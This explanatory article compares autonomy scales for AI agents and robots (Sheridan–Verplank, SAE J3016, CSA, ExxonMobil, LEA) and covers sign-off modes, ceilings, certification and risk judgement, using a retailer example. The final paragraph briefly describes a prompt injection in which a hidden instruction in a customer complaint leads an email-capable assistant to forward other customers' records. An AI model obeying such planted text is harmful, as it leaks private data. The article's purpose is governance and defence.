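# Autonomy levels for AI agents and fixed ceilings on autonomy for robots and other physical systems

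## What an autonomy level is and where the scales came from

An autonomy level is a step on a scale of how far an AI agent may act without a person's approval. Organisations use these scales to decide in advance which actions an agent may take alone and which need approval. Some schemes also set a maximum level for robots and other machinery, because their mistakes can hurt people.

Suppose a retailer's AI assistant can read a manager's calendar, issue a refund to a customer, and send a robot across the warehouse floor to fetch a pallet. Reading the calendar changes nothing, though it may expose a private appointment. A mistaken refund costs money, but the retailer can ask for it back or absorb the loss. A robot sent down an aisle where somebody is kneeling can injure that person, and no later correction can undo the injury. A single rule for when the assistant may act alone would either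 delay calendar reading for no reason or let it send the robot with too little oversight.

### The basic terms

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of an agent, as Mirsky notes in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025). In the standard AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. That includes even a thermostat, an example used in a VentureBeat survey of agent frameworks. In *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) apply a longer test from earlier work by Bommarito and colleagues. A system has minimal agency if it has a goal, perceives and can act. It is a full agentic system if it also repeats that cycle, adapts to feedback and has a defined stopping point. For questions of approval, it is enough to define an agent as software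 that pursues a goal, takes in information and acts on something outside itself.

*Autonomy* can mean a system's ability to choose its own actions or its permission to act without anyone's agreement. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) uses the first sense to distinguish autonomous systems, which can formulate several courses of action and select one, from automated systems, which follow rigid rules. Mirsky's example of an agent with no autonomy (Mirsky L0) is a factory arm that repeats a fixed sequence of motions even if the part is missing. The arm is at the bottom of a scale of ability because it decides nothing, but near the top of a scale of permission because nobody approves each motion. The levels that matter for sign-off concern permission, so an agent has more autonomy the less often it must wait for a person.

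*Capability* is what an agent is able to do, whether or not anyone permits it. *Allowed autonomy* is the level that an organisation has authorised for an agent, an action or a task. The assistant can issue refunds because it has a login to the payment system. The retailer decides separately whether it may do so alone, and may well require a clerk to approve every payment.

Liu and colleagues make a similar distinction when they score an agent's risk. One of their twelve dimensions, autonomy, runs from human involvement in every action to operation with no real-time oversight. Another, action authority, runs from read-only access to full authority to execute transactions. An assistant that has full refund powers but needs a clerk to approve each refund would score low on autonomy and high on action authority. One high score puts an agent in the top risk tier, so adding the clerk does not lower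 the tier. This seems sensible, because the clerk may be careless or somebody may switch off the approval step, and the assistant would still have its refund powers.

*Sign-off* is a person's approval, given before an action takes effect. Notifying someone afterwards or giving them a stop button does not count. A *physical action* moves, heats, opens, energises or otherwise changes something in the material world, directly or through another system. Including indirect changes matters for the retailer, because its assistant's instructions can move a heavy machine. Liu and colleagues sort agents into seven types, and an assistant that reaches a robot through a software interface would fit their "tool-using" type at least as well as their "embedded/physical" one. A *ceiling*, or hard cap, is the highest autonomy level that anyone can assign to a class of action, however well the agent performs.

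### Five arrangements for sign-off

Most of the practical choices come down to five modes.

- Advise only: the assistant reads a complaint and the order history and recommends a £40 refund. A clerk decides, and makes the payment in a separate program.
- Approval of each action: the assistant prepares the £40 payment and holds it. The money moves when the clerk presses "approve".
- Approval of a plan: the assistant proposes that the robot collect six pallets from aisle 4 and take them to the loading dock by a marked route. A supervisor approves the whole sequence once, and the robot carries it out.
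- Action within set limits: the assistant pays refunds of up to £50 on orders less than thirty days old without asking. Anything else goes to a clerk.
- Action under monitoring alone: the assistant looks up free slots in the calendar whenever it needs them. An administrator can read the log and cut off access.

The modes are ordered only roughly from less freedom to more. A supervisor who approves a plan for a whole night shift gives up more control than one who lets the robot move freely inside a fenced bay at walking pace, even though "within set limits" comes later in the list. The ranking is therefore of little use until someone states how long a plan may be and how wide the limits are.

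### Ten levels for undersea machines

Engineers were grading machine control in steps long before AI agents existed. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people control underwater vehicles remotely, and in particular how the degree of automation affects an operator searching for, recovering or handling objects. The operator could drive every joint of a mechanical arm by hand, or pass a routine job, such as unscrewing a nut, to a computer and watch for trouble. They distinguished ten levels of automation. The table follows the more compact wording in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) and adds the nearest of the five sign-off modes for each level.

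| Sheridan–Verplank level | What the computer does | Nearest sign-off mode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | None; the person does the work |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Advise only |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Advise only |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Advise only |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approval of each action |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | No exact match |
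| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Monitoring alone |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | Monitoring alone |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if the computer so decides | Monitoring alone, barely |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | None |

The Sheridan–Verplank scale measures how much of a single decision the computer takes over and how much it tells the person about it. For sign-off, the important boundary is between Level 5, where the computer acts only if the person approves, and Level 6, where it acts unless the person objects in time. A message such as "refund will go out in 30 seconds, press to cancel" is Level 6, although it may look like an approval step, because the refund goes out even if the clerk is away. From Level 7 upwards, the person has no say beforehand, and the levels differ mainly in what the computer tells the person.

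Plan approval and action within set limits have no rows of their own because the scale grades one decision at a time, and in both modes a single earlier approval covers a batch of decisions.

### Four functions in place of one

A single number also doesn't show which part of the work the computer is doing. Parasuraman and colleagues divided automation into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action, and carrying the action out. Each function can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can have a different level for each.

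In the warehouse, acquisition and analysis might be fully automatic, with scanners tracking every pallet and software working out which shelves will run short. For the decision, the assistant suggests a route for the robot, which doesn't move until a supervisor approves. "Level 5" describes that last step accurately, but applying it to the whole system would be misleading because the first two steps need no approval.

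The division also shows the limits of a sign-off. The supervisor approves the route based on information that the software collected and interpreted. If the scanners missed a person in aisle 4, she sees an empty aisle on her screen and approves the route in good faith.

Parasuraman and colleagues meant their model as a basis for choosing what to automate and how far. They argued that a designer should first consider how a given arrangement affects the performance of the people in it, because automation changes human work as well as replacing some of it, and can create new demands for coordination. The designer should then consider the reliability of the automation and the harm from bad outcomes. Sheridan's later comments are in slight tension with this aim. According to Canellas and Haga (2020), he explained in 2018 that levels of automation were never meant as "a prescription for designing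 automation". He also gave the US road-safety regulator's categories for automated vehicles as a key example of levels that did not suit their context. The two positions are compatible if the levels only name the options and the choice among them rests on other criteria, which is how the 2000 model works. Picking "Level 5" because it is the middle of the scale would ignore those criteria.

### Six levels for driving

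Those vehicle categories belong to the family of scales that most people now associate with "levels of autonomy". SAE International, an engineering standards body, first issued its document J3016 in 2014. The 2018 version, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, defines six levels, from 0 to 5, using three concepts. The *dynamic driving task* is the real-time work of driving, which consists of steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what appears, planning manoeuvres and signalling. The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which a feature is designed to work, such as congested traffic on a motorway with controlled access. The *fallback* is the response when something fails or the vehicle leaves that domain. Either a person takes over the driving, or the person or the system brings the car to a minimal-risk state.

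| SAE level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who handles the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person | Person |
| 1 | System does one of the two, person the other | Person | Person |
| 2 | System does both | Person | Person |
| 3 | System, within its domain | System | Person, when the system asks |
| 4 | System, within its domain | System | System |
| 5 | System, wherever a person could drive | System | System |

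NHTSA, the US regulator, describes SAE Levels 0 to 2 more plainly as "You drive, you monitor." The boundary between SAE Levels 3 and 4 has been less clear. At SAE Level 3 a person may stop watching the road but must be ready to drive again on request, while at SAE Level 4 nobody has to be ready. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) describes a joint revision with the International Organization for Standardization that chiefly clarified this distinction but also added terms for remote support.

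J3016 measures how roles are divided in driving. A person supervises, stands by, or does neither, depending on the level, but no level involves a person signing off on actions such as a steering movement beforehand, since a car at speed could not wait. J3016 also leaves the choice of destination outside the driving task, so even "full automation" leaves that decision to a person, and it is the one decision for which there is plenty of time to ask. In J3016's own example of an SAE Level 5 vehicle, a user types in where to go and the car does the rest.

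J3016 differs from a scale of permissions in two further ways. It describes the role that the design gives to each party, whatever the parties then do. A driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on still has the role of driver. Likewise, the label "approval of each action" describes what a clerk is supposed to do, and would still be correct if the clerk clicked "approve" without reading. J3016 is also descriptive by its own account and imposes no requirements, whereas a retailer that assigns a level to its assistant is making a rule. Mirsky, among others, has extended the SAE levels to agents in general, and a reader who sees "Level 4" in such a scale cannot tell from the number whether it describes a design or grants a permission.

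The operational design domain carries over better to physical systems than to software that browses the web, because the conditions for physical actions are easier to bound. In a warehouse, a fence and a speed limit mark them out. Sean Falconer, who works for the data company Confluent, argued in VentureBeat that the "road" for a digital agent is the entire internet, which changes all the time.

### Levels belong to actions

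J3016 assigns a level to the feature in use, not to the car. One of its examples is a vehicle with cruise control and lane centring, each at SAE Level 1, and a traffic-jam feature at SAE Level 3. The driver moves between levels several times in one trip. The retailer can likewise set a separate level for each of its assistant's tasks, with monitoring alone for the calendar, fixed limits for refunds and approval of a plan for the robot.

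This works only if the retailer tracks what each action triggers and assigns the action's autonomy level accordingly. Suppose every refund automatically creates a return order, and every return order sends the robot to clear a shelf. By issuing a £30 refund, well within the limits, the assistant would then move the robot through another system without anyone's approval.

A system's skill also does not determine how much it is allowed to do. Mirsky observes that grammar checkers are often better at grammar than most of their users, yet the classic ones only suggest corrections, and the writer decides whether to accept them. Owners can keep a highly capable system at a low level for as long as they like. They may have good reasons to, such as the harm a rare error could do or the wish to keep a decision in human hands, and better performance does not remove all of them.

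### Defaults and ceilings

A *default* is the level that applies when nobody has chosen another, and a ceiling is the highest level that can be chosen. Suppose the retailer sets the default for robot movements at approval of each action and the ceiling at approval of a plan. After a month without incidents, the warehouse manager raises the level to approval of a plan, and the software accepts the change. She then tries to let the robot move within set limits without approval of individual plans. The software rejects this change despite the robot's clean record, because it would exceed the ceiling. She can return to approval of each action whenever she wants.

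A strict default and a ceiling are easy to confuse because they produce the same behaviour until someone tries to raise the autonomy level. A product that comes with approval prompts switched on, and a menu item to switch them off, has a cautious default but no ceiling.

Whether a ceiling holds also depends on who is trying to raise it. If the retailer's administrator can edit the maximum on a settings page, the ceiling binds the warehouse manager but not the administrator or anyone who steals the administrator's password. A *non-configurable ceiling* is one that the user, the operator and the agent cannot raise through any setting. Raising it requires a new software release or changes to the source code or hardware.

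## How current scales divide decisions between agent and person

Anyone who sets a default or a ceiling on autonomy needs a scale to state it on. The recent scales measure different things, and none is an established standard. Researchers at the University of Washington grade agents by the role left to the user. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry body, grades them by whether a person approves actions, plans or boundaries. Engineers at ExxonMobil grade them by how much accountability the company is willing to accept. The robotics company Wybe Labs grades permissions, each for one robot doing one kind of task in one place.

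### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user's involvement. In their running example, a user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. They keep the agent's model, tools and computer the same and vary only the user's role, which shows that a developer can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability.

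- L1, operator: the user plans the research and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a report on request and completes lines of code. If it proposes an action unprompted, it waits for the user to agree.
- L2, collaborator: the agent drafts a plan, which the user edits directly. They divide the work, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time.
- L3, consultant: the agent plans and works for long stretches and asks the user for preferences and expert knowledge. The user can comment, pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take control or edit the output.
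- L4, approver: the agent displays its plan without asking for comments. It turns to the user only when something blocks it, such as a failure, a missing password or a consequential action that needs sign-off.
- L5, observer: the user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

The user gives up sole charge of the planning at L2, the power to take over at L3, a say in the plan at L4, and everything except the off-switch at L5. These distinctions are useful only if users know which role they have. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers define and evaluate agents, cites a study by Shome and colleagues in which participants were unsure of their role and some misunderstood when they needed to take over.

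The approver role is second from the top because an L4 user approves only a few things and the agent decides the rest, possibly including which actions are important enough to ask about. In the example, the user lists beforehand what needs approval, such as any login screen. Feng and colleagues leave open how an agent can reliably recognise a consequential action that isn't on the list. A retailer that forgot to list refunds, for example, would be relying on the agent to judge whether to ask about them.

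The scale's definition of a user also includes other AI agents. A customer-service agent could act as the approver for a payment agent, which would then qualify as L4 even though no person had approved anything. Anyone who wants a person's approval has to add that requirement to the level.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* is a conceptual essay that illustrates its levels with scenarios but doesn't test them. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published it in a project on AI and democratic freedoms, and its acknowledgements include an anonymous peer reviewer.

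### Actions, plans and boundaries

Jim Reavis (2026), the CSA's co-founder and chief executive, proposed six levels in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, numbered 0 to 5 after the SAE driving scale. At CSA Level 0, the system gives information or advice and people do everything else. At CSA Level 1, it can act, but each proposed action waits in a queue until a person approves, rejects or modifies it. At CSA Level 2, the person approves a plan or a batch of actions. For instance, a developer might approve a plan to reorganise a codebase, and the system would then make dozens of changes without asking about each one.

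At CSA Level 3, people approve only the boundary within which the agent acts. The boundary can limit the type of action (changing configuration files but not deleting them), the place (development systems but not live ones) or the value (approving expenses of up to $1,000 and passing larger ones to a person). At CSA Level 4, people watch for anomalies and intervene when something looks wrong, but no longer define narrow boundaries. A CSA Level 5 system can set its own goals and might modify its own behaviour. Reavis includes this level for completeness and doesn't consider it appropriate for businesses today.

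The biggest change for the person comes between CSA Levels 2 and 3, when she goes from approving a plan to approving a boundary. She no longer sees, even in outline, what the agent will do, only what it is supposed to be unable to do, so her approval has little effect unless software blocks everything outside the boundary. Reavis therefore asks for limits that a machine can read and enforce, and considers a written policy alone meaningless if the agent can still access the forbidden systems.

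He offered the scheme as "an invitation to a conversation" and said he was uncertain whether it was worth developing. He also estimated, from conversations with practitioners and surveys he didn't name, that most organisations deploying agents have no formal classification of autonomy. According to its own notice, version 2.0 of the scheme was produced with AI assistance and has not had an official CSA review. "CSA Level 3" is therefore a convenient label and doesn't imply that the CSA has adopted the scale.

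### Accountability at ExxonMobil

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), all of ExxonMobil, propose five Allowed Autonomy Levels (AAL) for use inside the company. Their governing principle is that an agent shouldn't operate at a higher level than the organisation is prepared to be accountable for. Each level has a nickname that describes the person's role.

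- AAL A1, "hands on": the agent does one bounded task when a person calls it, and that person corrects any mistake.
- AAL A2, "instructions on": the agent gives advice, and people carry out everything. Bad advice can still lead to bad decisions.
- AAL A3, "eyes on": the agent carries out a workflow of several steps under supervision.
- AAL A4, "mind on": people set the goal, the criteria for success and the guardrails, but don't approve individual steps. Actions may be irreversible.
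- AAL A5, "mind off": people authorise policies before operation begins, and the agent makes and executes decisions within them.

At higher levels, the cause of a failure lies further from the moment of action. At AAL A1, a person made a bad decision and can correct it. At AAL A4, Zheng and colleagues expect failures to come more often from a badly specified goal or guardrail than from an error in execution. At AAL A5, they treat failure as a breakdown of governance and hold the organisation that delegated the authority responsible.

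The order of the lowest two levels makes more sense as a ranking of how much judgement the agent contributes than as a ranking of its permission to act. When a clerk tells an assistant to refund a particular order and it does exactly that, it seems to be working at AAL A1. An assistant that can only recommend refunds is one level higher, at AAL A2, although it can't pay anyone.

AAL A3 is less definite than its nickname suggests. An action at this level must have a person's approval, be reversible, or come with some means of limiting the damage. An agent at AAL A3 may therefore act with or without a person's approval. Zheng and colleagues warn that reversibility depends heavily on the application. For example, a code change in a version-control system is easy to undo, but a control command sent to a chemical process isn't.

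One of Zheng and colleagues' two deployed systems shows how unreliable the reversibility test can be. The system finds and repairs gaps in a data platform that takes in readings from drilling sensors. It could run at AAL A4, but the company keeps it at AAL A3 because an unsupervised job to fill in missing data might corrupt other databases downstream. Zheng and colleagues defend AAL A3 partly on the grounds that the repairs are reversible. But they also warn that a bad repair can lower data quality silently, and people can't reverse an error they haven't noticed. The human supervisor, who approves consequential repairs, is probably a stronger safeguard here than reversibility.

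The other system answers questions about oil-field operations for engineers who would otherwise have to review about 20,000 unstructured reports a year. Zheng and colleagues judge it capable of AAL A3 but keep it at AAL A2, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is down the well.

Both examples come from the scale's designers. The scale builds on a review process that the company has used for two years, but the designers leave it to future work to determine whether different teams would assign the same level to the same system. They criticise Feng and colleagues for offering no way to assess an agent's capabilities or the consequences of giving it a particular level. The criticism is accurate, although Feng and colleagues were describing possible roles and explicitly declined to recommend one over another.

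### One robot, one task, one site

Levels of Earned Autonomy (LEA), the Wybe Labs scale, assigns a level to each *grant*, an authorisation for one identified robot to do one class of task at one site. As Eide and Holt (2026) explain in *ARC*, the same robot can hold several grants at different levels, perhaps a high one for moving boxes in a closed warehouse and a lower one for deliveries in a care home. The site operator and a named responsible person authorise each grant.

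The levels run from teleoperation (LEA A0) through assisted execution (LEA A1), supervised task autonomy (LEA A2), conditional autonomy (LEA A3) and limited high autonomy (LEA A4) to open autonomy (LEA A5). These names leave much to interpretation, but Eide and Holt's account of what can go wrong clarifies some of them. A teleoperated robot causes harm only when its human operator does. At LEA A3 the robot can make errors of judgement over long periods without anyone observing it, and at LEA A4 it can do harm at scale before anyone can intervene. No robot can be rated LEA A5, because the scheme defines no way to qualify for it.

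Supervision decreases from one LEA level to the next, but Eide and Holt don't tie any level to the approval of a single action or a plan. That may be reasonable for a machine that makes many small movements a minute, but you can't tell from an LEA level alone whether a person has to sign off on what the machine does.

Eide and Holt's paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and it comes from the company proposing the scheme. LEA is a committee draft, and Wybe Labs is inviting comments on it until 30 November 2026. Eide and Holt state that LEA is neither an adopted standard nor a legally recognised form of authorisation.

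### The same refund on four scales

The same label can mean different things on different scales. At ExxonMobil, "A2" means advice only, while in LEA it means supervised work by a robot. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), an A2 agent may take a consequential action once a person, or an equivalent external check, has approved it. The paper includes a warning that its levels aren't universal.

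The table compares the four scales with the five sign-off modes. "Roughly" marks a level that only partly fits, and "no match" means the scale has no level for that mode.

| Sign-off mode | Feng and colleagues | CSA | ExxonMobil AAL | LEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise only | L1, roughly | Level 0 | A2 | No match |
| Approval of each action | L1 or L4, roughly | Level 1 | A3, roughly | No match |
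| Approval of a plan | L2 or L3, roughly | Level 2 | A3, roughly | No match |
| Action within set limits | L4, roughly | Level 3 | A3, A4 or A5, roughly | A3 or A4, roughly |
| Action under monitoring alone | L5 | Level 4 | A3, roughly | A2, roughly |

The CSA scale fits best because it also counts what a person approves. AAL A3 appears in four of the five rows because approval is only one way to satisfy it. In the LEA column, monitoring comes at a lower level than action within limits, the reverse of the CSA order, because a person supervising a robot is probably watching it work, whereas an administrator who monitors calendar lookups may read the log a week later. Some levels have no row, including LEA A0, where a person drives the robot, and AAL A1, where the person's command already contains the approval.

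For example, a customer reports a broken kettle, and the retailer's assistant prepares a £40 refund, which goes out when a clerk approves it. This is Level 1 on the CSA scale and AAL A3 on ExxonMobil's. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the level depends on who did the work before the approval. It is L4 if the assistant handles the complaint by itself and stops only for the payment, but closer to L1 if the clerk runs the case and the assistant only offers to make the payment at the end. LEA has no level for the refund because there is no robot and no site. It would apply only if a robot had to fetch the returned kettle, and then only to the robot's task.

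If the retailer now lets the assistant pay refunds of up to £50 without asking, the CSA level rises from 1 to 3. The ExxonMobil level may not change if the retailer counts a refund as reversible because it can ask for the money back. An L4 agent also stays at L4 if the clerk still approves the larger payments. The clerk no longer sees most refunds, yet a manager using either of those two scales could conclude that the assistant's autonomy was unchanged.

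### Checking a claimed level

The company that builds or deploys an agent usually has an interest in the autonomy level it claims for the agent. Reavis lists how to audit that level as an unresolved question. Feng and colleagues point out that evaluations of agents rely mainly on capability benchmarks. These usually measure how accurately an agent completes its tasks, and they can't show whether an agent that could finish alone would stop and ask.

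Feng and colleagues propose an *autonomy certificate*, a digital document that states the highest level at which an agent can operate, given its technical specification (model, prompts and tools) and its environment. A third party would issue it, which could be a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, which evaluates AI models, or a company. The developer would submit a working agent and an *autonomy case*, which gives evidence and argument that the agent behaves at the claimed level and no higher. The third party would run its own private tests and either issue the certificate or ask for a revised agent or case. The developer would have to renew the certificate if a new tool or environment invalidated it.

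Feng and colleagues suggest measuring an agent's level with an *assisted evaluation*, in which a user stands by to help the agent with a set of benchmark tasks. The evaluator first sets a success threshold, T. In the first round the agent works alone, and if it reaches T on all the main tasks, it counts as L5. If it doesn't, the user starts to approve and reject actions, as an L4 user would, and then to give advice, as an L3 user would, getting more involved each round until the agent reaches T. The logs of what the user did then determine the agent's level, which is the highest one at which the agent reaches T with the user involvement typical of that level. Showing that an agent is L1 takes five rounds, so they suggest starting at the level the evaluator expects and moving up or down from there.

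The assigned level depends on the threshold T as well as the agent. For example, a refund assistant might handle 88% of test complaints correctly by itself and 96% when a clerk approves or rejects its payments. It would be an L4 agent if T were 95% and an L5 agent if T were 85%.

A more serious difficulty is that the test measures how much help an agent *needs*, while the certificate is supposed to limit how far it will go without help. An assistant with a proper approval gate can't complete a refund when nobody is there to approve it, so it fails the first round and gets a lower level, as it should. But an incompetent assistant with no gate also fails that round and gets a lower level, because it pays the wrong amounts, even though nothing prevents it from paying people whenever it likes. The success rate doesn't distinguish the two, so an evaluator would have to check what took effect during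 the round with no user present. If any money left the account, the claim that a clerk approves every refund is false, whatever the assistant's score. The private tests that Feng and colleagues want the certifying body to run could include this check, which would take less work than five rounds of benchmark tasks.

### What one number leaves out

Even a correctly verified level may be a poor guide to risk. An assistant that can pay refunds of up to £50 and one that can pay up to £5,000 are both at CSA Level 3. The first could pay £50 each to a thousand customers a day, £50,000 in total, without exceeding its limit for a single payment. The level doesn't measure how broad the permission is, how long it lasts or how much damage an error could do. Reavis concedes much of this, writing that CSA Level 3 can be quite safe with narrow, well-enforced boundaries but can create significant exposure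 with poor ones, and that the same level carries a very different risk for reversible actions than for financial transactions.

A difference in level can also matter less than it seems to. Feng and colleagues imagine an L5 agent that generates revenue by itself and an L4 agent that can do the same once its user gives a simple approval. A safety assessment that tested both without a user would rate the L4 agent safer because it failed to generate revenue, but they argue that the two pose similar risks in practice.

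Zheng and colleagues build scope into the level, from a single local task at AAL A1 to the whole organisation at AAL A5. But less supervision doesn't always come with wider scope, so a single level can't always represent both. For example, looking up free slots in a calendar is a tiny task that hardly needs supervision. Its scope suggests AAL A1, but its lack of oversight suggests AAL A4 or higher.

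The usual reply is that a level should belong to an action or a task, as it does in J3016, and several recent designs work this way. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), an agent holds a separate level for each skill. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026) describes a prototype for mine dispatchers with three settings (suggestion, approval and automatic), which the operator can choose for each type of situation and each agent. LEA goes further and gives each grant several parts besides its autonomy level. In one of Eide and Holt's examples, a robot that delivers meals in a care home has the record "A2/C1/E1/LM1 PROVISIONAL". This means supervised autonomy, work near people without physical assistance, a certified institution, software that changes only through tested updates, and a grant still on probation.

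*An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) bases the level of autonomy on the task, its context and the pattern of collaboration. It also splits authority into the power to carry out a task, to break it into smaller ones, to start new tasks without an outside trigger, and to change how people and agents work together. An assistant that can start new tasks, such as searching old orders for late deliveries and refunding them unprompted, has much more power than one that pays £40 when a customer complains, even if both have the same spending limit.

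This reply largely answers the objection, but it can require many more entries. A retailer with 40 kinds of action at three sites might need 120 entries instead of one, and Reavis worries about how to allow such variation without making the scheme unwieldy. Each entry also needs its own limits. "CSA Level 3 for refunds" is still vague, while "CSA Level 3 for refunds up to £50 each and £1,000 a day, until 31 March" states the scope and duration and caps the loss.

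Assigning levels to separate tasks can still miss what the tasks do in combination. In ExxonMobil's data-repair system, each component agent is at the third of the company's five capability levels, but Zheng and colleagues place the whole system at the fourth because the components together can find a gap, diagnose it and start the repair. They conclude that capability should be assessed for the composed system. The retailer's chain from refund to return order to robot should also be assessed as a whole.

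Detailed settings also leave more room for mistakes, which are dangerous if no other safeguard catches them. The mining design includes an independent layer of health and safety rules, but the current prototype relies on its autonomy settings alone to send safety-critical and irreversible actions to a human dispatcher. One wrong setting could let such an action go ahead without the dispatcher's approval.

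## How an action is given a level and how the level changes

Whoever chooses each of those settings should preferably use a method that a colleague could repeat and check. At ExxonMobil, reviewers start with what an agent can do and work down to a level whose risk the company accepts.

### From capability to permission

The procedure that Zheng and colleagues propose runs as follows.

1. Reviewers assess the agent's capability on a scale from C1 to C5. The result sets the highest level they may allow, which is AAL A1 for a C1 agent, AAL A2 for a C2 agent, and so on.
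2. They ask whether the risk would be acceptable at that level. If it would, the agent gets the level. If not, they go down one level and ask again.
3. If the risk is unacceptable even at AAL A1, the company doesn't deploy the agent in its current form, and the developers have to redesign it.

A C1 system, such as a model that labels objects in camera images, returns a result when somebody calls it. A C2 agent reasons well enough to advise, and a C3 agent can complete a task that a person has defined, such as analysing a dataset. A C4 agent needs only a goal, such as producing a market report, and works out the tasks itself. A C5 agent could run a whole operation for long periods and adapt as conditions change, though Zheng and colleagues say it is debatable how many such systems exist.

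ExxonMobil's data-repair system reached C4 but not C5, because it doesn't continuously monitor itself and adapt. C4 technically allowed AAL A4, but the company chose AAL A3 because it wasn't prepared to let the system run unsupervised on a data platform that live operations depend on. Zheng and colleagues accept the remaining risk partly because people can check the output against independent records, each component reasons in short chains of three or four steps, and the system keeps a log that nobody can alter.

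They consider AAL A2 workable too, with the agent recommending repairs and people carrying them out. The company could start there, build better tools for reversing repairs, move up to AAL A3, and go back if conditions worsened. None of these moves would need a new capability assessment, because the agent's abilities would not have changed. By the same logic, a better model may raise the highest level open to an agent without raising the level at which the agent is permitted to act.

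The procedure finds the most autonomy the company can tolerate, which may be more than the task needs. Reviewers start at the highest level and stop at the first acceptable one, so nobody has to justify giving the agent that much autonomy. If they started at the lowest level and had to justify each step up, they would often choose a lower level.

The odd order of the lowest two levels also means that the last step down may not reduce risk. If reviewers decided that even advice about refunds was too risky, stepping down to AAL A1 would let the assistant pay a refund on command. That would reduce the risk only if the reviewers also narrowed the task or the person giving the command knew better than the assistant.

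The main difficulty is deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Zheng and colleagues rely on the company's existing risk questionnaires, which they don't reproduce, and advise other organisations to use their own. Two companies could therefore follow the same flowchart and give the same agent different levels.

### What goes into the risk judgement

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has published guidance that covers this judgement. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, announced the first version in Davos in January 2026 (MDDI press release, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). Version 1.5 followed in May and draws on feedback from more than 60 companies. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI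 Governance Framework For Agentic AI*).

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) divides risk into impact and likelihood. Impact depends on how much error the business can tolerate, whether the agent can reach sensitive data or outside systems, how many kinds of action it can take, and whether people can reverse its actions. Likelihood rises with the agent's freedom to choose its steps, the complexity of the task and the whole system, and exposure to untrusted content such as web pages. It can also rise when an outside supplier runs the agent and the organisation can't see how it works. IMDA adds that some tasks don't suit an agent and are better left to a fixed workflow.

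One of these inputs is the agent's autonomy, which the reviewers are also trying to decide. They can avoid circular reasoning by assessing the risk at a proposed level, changing the level and assessing it again, as ExxonMobil's reviewers do.

For a single action, the list comes down to the size of the harm, its scope, its duration and its reversibility. These interact, so reviewers have to judge them together. Suppose the retailer lets its assistant pay refunds of up to £50 each and £1,000 a day in total, and an accountant checks the payments once a week. A faulty or hijacked assistant could lose £7,000 before anyone noticed. Checking every day would cut the possible loss to £1,000 without delaying honest customers' refunds. With weekly checks, the retailer would have to lower the daily limit to about £143 to get the same reduction.

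IMDA also recommends authorising agents for a limited time or a single session by default. It advises that users shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves, so a clerk who may approve payments of up to £50 couldn't let an agent pay £500. In IMDA's case study of the company Terminal 3, the human resources director issues the payroll agent a digital credential before each monthly run. The credential is valid only for that run and limits whose records the agent may use and how much it may transfer in total. Hardware blocks anything outside those terms.

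Another IMDA case study shows how Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, turned such inputs into levels when it replaced its own IT ticketing system with an agent. Dayos first scored every type of ticket on how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of tickets, such as password resets and access requests, went into a tier the agent handles without an engineer. For another 30%, such as corrections to the links between business systems, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. The agent does no work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes and releases of new software to live systems.

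Dayos reports that the switch took 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licences. The case study shows that a company can run such a scheme, but it doesn't show that Dayos put each ticket type in the right tier, because it gives no error rates for any tier.

### Undoing an action and undoing its consequences

Reversibility appears in nearly every scheme for setting levels, and people easily misjudge it because the word can mean undoing an action or undoing its effects. Suppose the assistant posts the password to the retailer's customer database in a chat channel that outside contractors can read, then deletes the message a minute later. Anyone who copied the password still has it. The retailer can change the password to prevent further use, but if a contractor has already downloaded the customer list, nobody can make those customers' addresses private again.

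Reviewers therefore need to ask whether the system can return to its earlier state and, separately, whether anyone can repair the harm done in the meantime. Whether the harm can be repaired often depends on how quickly somebody notices. IMDA warns that a change may be hard to reverse if it triggers obligations, such as a contract or a sale. For example, an order is easy to cancel in the database, but the supplier may already have bought the materials.

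Dayos's lowest tier looks less safe once these questions are separate. The company treats password resets as fully reversible and reasons that it can correct any error without lasting damage. But if the agent gives the new password to an impostor, he can read the employee's email until an engineer resets the password again, and the second reset doesn't change what he has read. The agent asks the user to confirm its proposed solution, but here the user is the impostor. The reviewer who audits a sample of tickets biweekly might find the mistake, though possibly days too late. A reset that sends a link only to the employee's registered phone would be much safer to automate, even though it is no easier to undo.

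Reading can lead to harm even though it changes nothing in the system, depending on what else the agent can do. An assistant that reads customer records but can't send anything outside the company exposes little. If it can also send email, a customer could hide an instruction in a complaint to forward other people's records, and nobody can recall a record once it has been forwarded.

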